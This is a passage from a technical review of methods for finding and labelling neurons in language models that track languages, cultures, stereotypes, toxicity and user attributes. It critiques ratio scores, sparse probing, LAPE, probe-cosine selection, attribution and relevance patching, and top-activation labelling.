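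Unequal group sizes distort the results in two ways. First, one extreme ratio shifts an average more when there are few sentences, so targets with few sentences are more likely to have the highest averages. Second, categories with more sentences have more chances to appear in the list of top scores. StereoSet has 962 sentences on race, 810 on profession, 255 on gender and 79 on religion. If stereotypes played no role and each sentence were equally likely to produce an outlier, a list of the top 200 would contain about 91, 77, 24 and 8 entries from these categories. D'Souza's list for MLP outputs has 76, 90, 28 and 6. D'Souza also suspects that group size explains why race and profession dominate.

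Setting each of the 100 top-scoring MLP coordinates to zero, one at a time, changed the log-likelihood of the stereotypical word by 0.03% on average, and in 41% of cases the word became more likely. The largest reduction across all the components tested is 2.38% in the paper's text but 0.71% in its table. Whichever figure is correct, the ratio poorly predicted which components affected the output.

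Averaging the activations before dividing, and adding a constant to both averages, gives a safer ratio. With a constant of 0.1, neurons A, B and C from the earlier table score 2.8, 2.0 and 2.0, so C no longer ranks first. This works only if the averages are not negative. For MLP outputs, a standardised mean difference or AUROC, computed with equal numbers of sentences per category, is a better choice.

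### Sparse probing and the first context neurons

All these selectors score neurons one at a time, so they can miss a group that is informative only in combination. Sparse probing, the method of Gurnee and colleagues, trains a classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons from a layer:

$$P(\text{attribute}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the sum to a probability, $b$ and $w_j$ are learned numbers, and $S$ is the chosen set of neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe amounts to a threshold on a single neuron. With larger $k$, it can find groups such as the three neurons that together identify "social security".

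Choosing $S$ is difficult because a layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons and therefore about 134 million possible pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons with the largest mean differences. They then either trained a series of probes, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time, or, for small $k$, used an optimisation method that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that have the attribute) and recall (the share of texts with the attribute that the probe flags).

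A probe that searches for the smallest sufficient set of neurons tends to leave out duplicates. If two neurons carry the same signal, adding the second doesn't improve the classification, so the probe keeps only one. One is enough for reading the attribute, but the omission is a problem for controlling behaviour because editing one neuron leaves the other intact. Removing the selected neurons and probing again can reveal the duplicates.

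High accuracy also doesn't prove that the ranking is good. Antverg and Belinkov paired several classifiers with several rankings, across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In some, a strong classifier given the worst-ranked neurons first beat a weaker one given its own top-ranked neurons. Rankings are comparable only when they are tested with the same classifier, and the comparison should include randomly chosen neurons.

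In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probing to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For context features, they used European Parliament speeches in different languages, source files in different programming languages, and documents from different parts of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage and trained the probe on these averages.

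An average over whole passages can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so the researchers compared the same token in different contexts. In Pythia 1B, one neuron in layer 6 activates on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, although many of them also use that keyword. They found similar neurons for French and for US patent office documents. These comparisons are much better evidence of context dependence than a high score on whole passages.

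They then fixed individual context neurons at zero. Prediction error rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in others. The French neuron's effect was 40 times smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, which has about 1/44 as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is consistent with larger models using more neurons to track French.

Even high scores depend on which negative examples the investigator includes. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare in a random sample of text that they barely affected the score.

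### Activation-probability entropy for language neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a selector for several contexts at once, which they call language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron $j$ and language $k$, it starts from the share of tokens at which the neuron's gate is open:

$$p_j^k = P\big(\mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x) > 0 \mid \text{language } k\big)$$

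Dividing these shares by their sum gives numbers that add up to 1, and LAPE is their entropy:

$$\tilde p_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{k'} p_j^{k'}}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \log \tilde p_j^k$$

The score is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron is equally active in all of them. Low scores therefore mark language neurons. Four invented neurons show how it behaves:

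| Neuron | French | English | German | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| G | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

E has the same score as D although it is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues require an activation probability above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in at least one language. This cut-off was 0.515 in Llama 2 70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, reports cut-offs of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. LAPE finds neurons that are nearly exclusive to a few languages, so it misses F, which is nearly always active in French and active half the time elsewhere. F's average over a passage would identify French well, but its score is close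 to that of G, whose activity does not depend on language.

LAPE uses only the gate, so it doesn't measure the activation's size or sign, which also depend on $u_j \cdot x$. It can therefore find neurons that respond to a language with negative activations, but it can't distinguish them from neurons that respond with positive ones.

Tang and colleagues scored neurons using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each of seven languages and kept the 1% with the lowest LAPE scores. In Llama 2 70B, this gave about 23,000 neurons. Six of the languages have between 4,980 and 6,154 neurons each, and English has only 836. These counts add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron is assigned to 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE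 counts such shared neurons as specific to each language.

Tang and colleagues compared selection methods by using each to choose 1% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B and setting those neurons to zero. Zeroing the neurons chosen by LAPE mostly raised prediction error in the language they were chosen for. When the researchers replaced activation probabilities with average activations, zeroing one language's neurons also affected other languages. For example, zeroing the Indonesian neurons raised prediction error on Spanish text. This is good evidence that, at least for languages, selecting neurons by how often they activate works better than selecting them by their average activation.

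It's less clear that these neurons respond to language as a context. About 7,000 of the 23,000 are in the second layer of Llama 2 70B, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. Some of the early ones may be word-form neurons, such as ones that fire on common Chinese characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, argues in its title that the writing system matters most. Comparing the same token in two languages, as with "return" in Go, is impossible if the languages share no characters. Texts in one language but two alphabets, such as Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script, would help to show whether the neurons respond to the language or to its written form.

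The 1% rule is another weakness. It always selects 1% of the neurons, whether the model has many language neurons or none, so the total doesn't measure how common they are.

### Subtracting language from culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, adapted LAPE to culture by replacing languages with cultures in the formula. They collected 85.2 million tokens of proverbs, survey statements, social norms, literature and other material from six cultures, each in its own language (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian). They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

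Text about Danish norms that is also in Danish will activate neurons for Danish. To remove these, Namazifard and Galke found language neurons separately with LAPE on Wikipedia, and subtracted them from the culture neurons:

$$\mathbb{P}_m = \mathbb{C}_m \setminus \mathbb{L}_k$$

Here $\mathbb{C}_m$ is the set of neurons for culture $m$, and $\mathbb{L}_k$ is the set for its language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, setting these "pure" culture neurons to zero increased prediction error by about 76.3% as much as setting all the culture neurons to zero. The error rose mostly for the matching culture, and zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

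The random control shows that the selected neurons matter for this text, but not that they matter because of its culture. Subtraction removes only the language neurons that LAPE found, and LAPE selects only 1% of neurons. A neuron that just misses the cut-off for Danish on Wikipedia therefore counts as a pure culture neuron if it makes the cut-off on the cultural texts. The two collections also differ in genre. A neuron for informal Danish could fire rarely on Wikipedia and often on the cultural texts, so the subtraction would not remove it even if it had nothing to do with Danish values. Since the test texts are in the same six languages, damage to a model's command of informal Danish would also raise the measured error.

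A proper test would cross language with culture, as with gender and topic, using English texts about Danish customs and Danish texts about American customs. A neuron that tracks Danish culture should be more active on the first set, and one that tracks the Danish language should be more active on the second.

Namazifard and Galke also found no neurons common to all six cultures and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. The method practically guarantees this result, because a neuron that is frequently active for all six cultures has a nearly uniform distribution and so a high entropy, which excludes it from the lowest 1%. The size of the selected set is no more informative, since the 1% cutoff fixes it at 4,588 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

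### Reading weights instead of activations

One popular selector doesn't use the neuron's activations at all. The investigator trains a probe to recognise the attribute in the residual stream, which gives a direction $w$, and scores each neuron by the cosine similarity between $w$ and the neuron's output vector:

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \frac{w \cdot v_j}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Training the probe requires labelled texts, but scoring the neurons then requires only the model's weights. A rarely active neuron can therefore get a high score even if it never fired on those texts.

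In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this score to find neurons for toxic language in GPT-2 medium. The probe they used classified comments with 94% accuracy. Many of the top output vectors promote insults and swear words. Hu and colleagues used the same score for race and ethnicity. For each group, they took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last four layers and kept those whose output vectors promote words clearly related to the group.

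The output vector is the same for every input, so the score measures what a neuron adds when it is active, but not which inputs activate it. For example, Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to be less toxic using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. All the model's weights stayed almost the same, with cosine similarities above 0.99 between the old and new versions, so the toxic neurons would have nearly the same scores before and after. But their average activations fell, and the model's toxicity score dropped from 0.453 to 0.208.

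In gated models, a neuron with a high score can push the residual stream away from the attribute if its activations on real text are negative.

Neurons can also match a probe by chance. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the last four layers have 57,344 neurons. If their output vectors pointed in random directions, the best match to any given probe would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07. A ranking has a top 20 even if every match is accidental, so investigators should report the scores as well as the ranks. Keeping only neurons that promote suitable words removes many accidental matches, but the words then can't serve as independent evidence that the neurons represent the group.

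When Hu and colleagues measured activations afterwards, the match with the intended groups was only partial. The neurons for Latino people responded clearly to statements about them in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while the neurons for Asian and Native American people responded more weakly to theirs. A simple repair is to multiply the projection by the neuron's average activation $\bar a_j$ on relevant text:

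$$c_j = \bar a_j\,\frac{w \cdot v_j}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) uses changes in this kind of projection to measure how much each neuron contributes to the drop in toxicity after preference training. Because the projection includes the neuron's activation, a neuron that never fires scores zero, and a neuron whose output vector points towards the attribute scores negative if its average activation is negative.

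## Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

The selectors so far do not test whether the model's answer depends on the neuron. Attribution scores address this by estimating how much each neuron contributed to one chosen output. But ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons this way will turn up some with large estimated effects in almost any network, and a large effect does not show what a neuron responds to.

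### Choosing what to measure

An attribution score needs a single number that summarises the model's output. The usual choice is a logit difference, where a logit is the model's score for one possible next token. For the prompt "The secretaries near the cars", the investigator might compare two verbs:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{have}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{has})$$

If $m$ is 2, "have" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "has". A neuron that raises the logits of both verbs equally leaves $m$ unchanged, so its measured effect is zero. The probability of "have" would be a worse measure because, once it is close to 1, it barely changes even when a neuron raises $m$ a lot.

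The ranking applies only to the answers chosen, so a search that compares "nurse" with "surgeon" may miss neurons that affect how much encouragement the user gets. When there is no obvious second answer, Arora and colleagues add up the five highest logits. Adding the same amount to every logit raises this sum but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so neurons can score highly without influencing which answer is most likely.

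### Replacing one activation at a time

Activation patching measures a neuron's effect directly. The investigator runs the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one, such as "The secretary near the cars", and records the activations. The next step is to rerun the original prompt with neuron $j$'s activation $a_j$ replaced by its counterfactual value $a_j'$, and to measure how far $m$ falls:

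$$E_j = m(a_j) - m(a_j')$$

The model recomputes everything after the replaced activation, so $E_j$ includes effects that pass through later blocks.

Patching one neuron at a time can miss neurons that duplicate each other's effect. Suppose $m = \min(a_1 + a_2, 2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Replacing either neuron's activation alone leaves $m$ at 2, so both neurons get a score of 0, although replacing both would reduce $m$ to 0. Patching in the other direction detects them, because copying either neuron's original activation into the counterfactual run raises $m$ from 0 to 2.

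The bigger problem is computing time. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so testing each one on 300 pairs of prompts takes about 138 million runs. At 100 runs a second, that is 16 days, and testing each neuron separately at each of six tokens would take about three months.

### One backward pass for all neurons

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a small change in activation,

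$$m(a_j') \approx m(a_j) + (a_j' - a_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

and substituting this into the definition of $E_j$ gives

$$E_j \approx (a_j - a_j')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

The gradient $\partial m / \partial a_j$ is the rate at which $m$ changes with the neuron's activation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds it for every neuron at every token in one backward pass. Each pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, or 900 passes for 300 pairs.

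The first factor, averaged over pairs, is the mean activation difference that simpler selectors use. The gradient weights this difference by how much the output depends on the neuron. For example, a neuron whose activation differs by 5 between the prompts but whose gradient is 0.01 scores 0.05, which is lower than the 0.2 for a neuron with a difference of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4.

In the last block, the gradient has a simple form. Leaving normalisation aside, it is

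$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = (w_{\text{have}} - w_{\text{has}}) \cdot v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the neuron's output vector, and $w_{\text{have}}$ and $w_{\text{has}}$ are the rows of the final matrix that produce the two logits. For neurons in earlier blocks, the gradient also includes every route through later attention and MLP layers, and here the approximation can fail.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

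A gradient describes how the output changes near the current activation, but the counterfactual activation may be far away. Suppose the output is $\min(v, 2)$ and $v$ falls from 3 to 1. The output then falls by 1, from 2 to 1. But the gradient at $v = 3$ is 0, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 2 × 0 = 0. Using the gradient at $v = 1$ would give an estimate of 2 × 1 = 2, twice the true change.

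Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two values:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (a_j - a_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{a_j' + t(a_j - a_j')}\,dt$$

Between 1 and 3, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the correct answer, 1.

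In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of points, using one backward pass for each, and averages the results. With ten evenly spaced points from 1.2 to 3, four lie below the kink at 2 and one lies exactly on it. The estimate is therefore between 0.8 and 1, depending on which gradient the software assigns at the kink.

If only one neuron moves along the path, the integral equals the patching effect, but every neuron needs its own set of runs. Moving many neurons together is much faster. Their scores add up to the effect of changing all of them, although an individual score can differ from the effect of patching that neuron alone.

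Two studies that both report integrated gradients may also have computed different scores. Arora and colleagues describe three versions for units inside a model. The first moves the model's input gradually from the counterfactual to the original, and at each step multiplies the gradient by the neuron's change at that step. The second follows the same path but multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's total change, which gives a different score if the neuron changes unevenly. The third, which they used for their main comparison, moves the activations themselves, as in the formula above.

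### Relevance patching

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's contribution among the units that feed into it. Its rules aim to keep the total constant from layer to layer. RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_j = (a_j - a_j')\,\rho_j$$

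To compute $\rho_j$, a program runs the model normally and then changes how the backward pass treats four operations. In effect, it computes the gradient of a simpler model that produces the same output on this prompt.

| Operation | Forward pass | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides a vector by its overall size | Treats the divisor as a constant |
| Swish | Multiplies $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 | Treats the factor as a constant |
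| Attention | Adds up vectors from different positions, with weights | Treats the weights as constants |
| Gated MLP | Multiplies the gate term by the input term | Halves the gradient |

For Swish, replacing the true gradient with a constant factor can reverse the gradient's sign. At $z = -3$, the output is about −0.14 and the true gradient is about −0.09, so a small increase in $z$ makes the output more negative. The constant factor is about 0.05. Unlike the true gradient, it accounts for the whole output relative to zero, since multiplying it by −3 gives about −0.14.

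The halving in the last row corrects for double counting. With the Swish factor $s$ held constant, a neuron's activation is $s\,(g_j \cdot x)(u_j \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the incoming vector and $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's gate and input vectors. Doubling $x$ quadruples this product, and multiplying $x$ by its gradient gives

$$x \cdot \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} = 2\,a_j$$

An activation of 5.7 would therefore pass back 11.4 units of relevance, and the total would double again at every gated MLP on the path.

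RelP only partly solves the saturation problem. At $v = 3$, $\min(v, 2)$ equals $v$ times 2/3. If $v$ falls from 3 to 1, RelP holds the 2/3 constant and estimates a drop of 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33. This is closer to the true drop of 1 than the gradient's estimate of 0, but it would be exact only if $v$ fell to zero.

Treating the attention weights as constants also means that RelP leaves out a neuron's effect on which earlier tokens a later block attends to. Some neurons may affect the answer mainly in this way, perhaps including one that helps the model find a user's earlier remark about her religion.

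Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested the method on sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", with counterfactual prompts that swapped the two people's roles. They compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching across 100 pairs of prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. Attribution patching and RelP differed most on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

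These figures don't show that RelP ranks individual neurons correctly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all coordinates of each MLP output before computing the correlation, so errors on individual coordinates could cancel out.

RelP's advantage may also depend on the model. On a benchmark of five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP and plain attribution patching had the same average error, 0.08. That benchmark involves ranking whole attention heads and MLPs. Their tests on individual neurons compared RelP only with integrated gradients, so those tests don't establish that RelP beats the plain gradient for neurons.

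### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these scores to find how few neurons account for a behaviour. They took four sentence patterns in which the verb must agree with the subject, including the one about secretaries and cars. For each pattern, they ranked the neurons of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the top-ranked neurons on 40 other pairs.

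Interpretability researchers call such a set of neurons a circuit. Two measures describe how well a circuit $C$ accounts for the model's behaviour. Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when every neuron outside $C$ is at its mean activation, $m(M)$ the value for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the value with all neurons at their means, and $m(\bar C)$ the value with only the circuit's neurons at their means. Then

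$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.2, and setting every neuron to its mean reduces it to 0.2. If the circuit alone gives 4.0, its faithfulness is (4.0 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, completeness is (0.4 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2), or 0.05.

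A circuit can be faithful but incomplete when the model has redundant neurons. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to produce the correct verb, a circuit containing only one group is perfectly faithful, but the model still produces the correct verb without it. Completeness is the more useful measure for controlling behaviour, because switching off a circuit won't remove a behaviour that other neurons can produce.

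With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used only one. A neuron is counted once for each token at which it appears in the circuit, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. On the pattern with secretaries and cars, for example, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three tokens. Attention also kept operating during the tests, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism.

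Earlier studies found neurons much less efficient than sparse autoencoder features, partly because they measured the MLP's output after the final projection, as D'Souza did for stereotypes. Under integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden-layer neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these output coordinates. The gap was similar in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs.

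Most of this advantage remained when Arora and colleagues selected neurons without counterfactual prompts, using zero in place of $a_j'$. The method can then be used on natural text, but activity common to all prompts no longer cancels out. In later experiments, Arora and colleagues had to exclude 12 neurons by hand because they were active on every task and at many tokens.

A mechanism can be complicated even when the list of neurons is short. It took about 100,000 connections between the top 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness.

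### From Dallas to Austin

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas tests whether attribution can also find intermediate steps, since a model might first recall Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by their contribution to the five highest logits, without using counterfactual prompts. They kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, which left 257 for the Dallas question. They then picked out 23 by hand, using automatic descriptions as a guide, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

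They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with capitals of other states. The "state" group never changed the top answer, although all six of its neurons had passed the threshold. Its neurons may raise the logits of several candidate answers equally, which increases the sum of logits without changing the top answer, or the rest of the prompt may supply the same information.

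The strongest evidence for the ranking comes from a layer 23 neuron in the "say a capital" group. It had the highest attribution score in its group for the Dallas question, and its effect carried over to other states, as it could switch most of the 50 answers from the capital to the state. The evidence that the model recalls Texas and then Austin is weaker, because the 23 neurons were the ones with the most meaningful descriptions, and 234 others also passed the threshold.

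A follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), replaced the hand-sorting with an algorithm. The algorithm gives each neuron one profile of how much its activation depends on each token of the prompt, and another of how much it promotes or suppresses each candidate answer. It groups neurons together only if both profiles are similar. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" therefore go into different groups if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Grouping them together would weaken the effect of changing the group.

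The algorithm sorted the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups, of which 25 appear in the results for Dallas. With no neurons changed, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one group of capital-city neurons to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Setting a "Dallas Texas" group to zero reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting any one of the other 23 groups to zero left "Austin" between 87.9% and 98.4%. Most of the neurons that pass an attribution threshold may therefore have little effect on the output, even in groups.

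### Neurons for languages and users

Attribution scores can also replace activations in the selectors from the previous section. Arora and colleagues computed an AUROC for each neuron from its contributions to the answer.

They first tried this on 10,000 addition problems with numbers up to 99. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. As a check, they searched for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by 2 to 9. They found almost none except for 2 and 5, the two divisors for which the last digit determines the remainder. Any search for context neurons would benefit from a similar check, using labels that don't help the model do its task.

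The language experiment used 54 prompts, which asked for the opposites of six words in each of nine languages. Hundreds of neurons separated one language from the others, with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The perfect scores are unlikely to be due to chance, because with six prompts in one language and 48 in the others, only about 0.04 unrelated neurons in the whole model would be expected to separate one language perfectly.

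One neuron in the last layer contributed 24% of the total on Hindi prompts and nothing on the others. But the answers were in Hindi too, so the neuron may just promote words in Hindi script. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the output language. Asking in Hindi for an answer in English would separate neurons that respond to the prompt's language from neurons that promote the answer's language.

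Their work on user modelling is the closest to the problem of sensitive attributes. In each prompt, a user mentions something about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a realistic Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers wrote the reply up to the gender field, so that the model's next word had to be a gender, and computed each neuron's contribution to that word. The table gives some of the results, with contributions as average shares of the total.

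| Gender | Neuron | AUROC | Contribution for this gender | Contribution for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Layer 25, no. 5082 | 0.902 | 5.00% | 2.27% |
| Male | Layer 24, no. 4684 | 1.000 | 5.18% | 0.98% |
| Non-binary | Layer 18, no. 7765 | 0.999 | 10.00% | 1.81% |
| Non-binary | Layer 20, no. 2837 | 0.999 | 2.69% | 0.11% |
| Non-binary | Layer 9, no. 4255 | 0.012 | 9.72% | 13.50% |

The first four neurons have automatic descriptions that mention gender or LGBTQ+ identities. The last is one of the 12 neurons that the researchers excluded elsewhere because they are always active. Seven of these 12 are among the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users. Their AUROCs may be low because contributions are measured as shares, and an always-active neuron's share falls when other neurons contribute more to an answer.

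A neuron's contribution can also vary when its activation does not. One neuron in the first layer responds to the word "gender", which the researchers had written into every reply. It still has an AUROC of 0.833 for men and 0.010 for non-binary users, probably because the rest of the model uses the same signal differently. Anyone looking for neurons that track gender should therefore check activations as well as contributions.

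Arora and colleagues did not change any of these neurons' activations, so the results don't show that the neurons control the model's guess. They call the dataset "relatively contrived". The knitting problem also applies here, because users of different genders may mention different hobbies. They also found that the model's guess about the user does not occur at a fixed token, which makes it harder to locate.

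### From one word to a conversation

All these rankings start from the logits of a single token. The verb, the capital and the gender are each one word, and the investigator knows in advance where it will appear. If a model gives a Muslim user different career advice, the difference may appear only in the third sentence and be spread over many words. The first word of the reply could be the same for everyone, and a ranking based on it would miss the neurons responsible for the difference.

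One experiment in the follow-up used free-text replies. Arora and colleagues took about 150 variants of a request for medical advice that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give unsafe answers. They computed attribution scores at the last token before the reply and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. For one version of the request, they then set groups to zero or doubled them, sampled 50 replies each time and had another language model judge them. Several of these changes greatly affected how often the advice was unsafe. A ranking based on the start of a reply can therefore find neurons that affect the whole reply.

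Some of the effects were not specific to medical safety. Setting one group of neurons to zero eliminated the unsafe replies, but that group seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general. Another change raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The experiment also concerned the user's question rather than the user's identity. The follow-up's other tasks were capitals and addition, so it did not extend the work on user modelling.

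In the follow-up, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of the same model and traced their strongest activations back to the preceding text. The previous eight tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on more distant text, as one would expect of context neurons. They also identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time, so scores computed only at the last token would miss its contribution.

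Attribution can work with whole replies if the investigator writes two of them in advance, for example one that encourages a user to apply for a job and one that discourages her. The output measure is then the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$m = \log P(\text{reply}_1 \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(\text{reply}_2 \mid \text{prompt})$$

This still gives a gradient for every neuron, so it needs little computation. But the ranking would include neurons that affect the wording of the two replies as well as neurons that affect their message, and the investigator would need several phrasings of each reply to tell the two kinds apart.

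## Checking what a selected neuron responds to

A selector returns the positions of neurons in a network, such as neuron 5082 in layer 25. To use them, the investigator needs a label for each neuron, a short description like "French text" or "the user is a woman". The label is a claim about how the neuron responds to every text the model might read, but investigators usually base it on a few dozen texts.

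### Labels from the strongest activations

The most common method is to run the model on a large set of texts, sort them by the neuron's highest activation in each, and read the top 20 or so. If they are all about rugby, researchers label the neuron "rugby".

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly may not be typical of the texts that activate it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on 50 texts about rugby and 4 on 5,000 texts about other sports. The top 20 texts are all about rugby, but only about 1% of the texts that activate the neuron are. Setting the neuron to zero would mostly affect texts about other sports.

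The top texts also can't show that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" fit every picture that activates the neuron, so ruling out "animal" requires checking pictures that don't activate it.

The top texts also can't show whether a neuron responds to context or to word forms. A French neuron's top words are all French in either case, so telling the two apart requires comparing its activation on the same token in different contexts, as with "return" in Go code.

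### Labels from the output vocabulary

A neuron's output vector $v_j$ can also suggest a label. Multiplying it by the model's final matrix gives one number for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot v_j$$

Here $w_t$ is the matrix's row for token $t$. Ignoring normalisation and the effects of later blocks, the tokens with the highest values are the ones the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. This method applies the logit lens, which treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final one. Hu and colleagues chose their race and ethnicity neurons partly by reading lists of these top tokens.

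Like the probe-based score for output vectors, the list doesn't show what activates the neuron. A neuron that promotes "pregnant" might fire on "six months". When the activation is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list instead. The lens also works less well in early layers, because many later blocks still act on the vector. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) concentrated on layers 18 and 22 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the residual stream lines up better with the final matrix.

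One list can mix several themes. To separate them, Avrahamy and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how strongly a few extreme values dominate a distribution:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $z_t$. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector that raises 0.1% of the tokens by the same amount and does not change the rest has a kurtosis of about 998. The ROTATE method searches for a vector that has high kurtosis but points in roughly the same direction as the neuron's own vector. It records the tokens that stand out, masks them and searches again, 50 times in all. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top tokens of the original list and masks them, did no better than chance on Gemma 2 2B.

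A language model then describes each vector from its top tokens and some activating texts. Neuron labels made by combining these descriptions won two to three times as many direct comparisons as labels from methods based on top-activating texts.

Avrahamy and colleagues also tested the separate descriptions, using vectors derived from the neurons' gate vectors. For each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched it and 40 that did not. A description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more on average. The pass rate was 71% in layer 18 of Llama, and 46% and 47% in the two Gemma layers. But the random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, despite the test's 5% significance threshold. Two sets of texts on different subjects probably rarely activate a neuron equally, so a difference in averages is weak support for a description.

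### How often the neuron fires and how often it is right

Checking a label involves measuring both how often the neuron fires when the attribute is present and how often the attribute is present when the neuron fires.

Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of the texts in which the user is Muslim and on 1% of all other texts. If the user is Muslim in 100 out of 10,000 texts, the neuron fires on 90 of those and on 99 of the other 9,900. The user is therefore Muslim in 90 of the 189 texts on which the neuron fires, or 48%.

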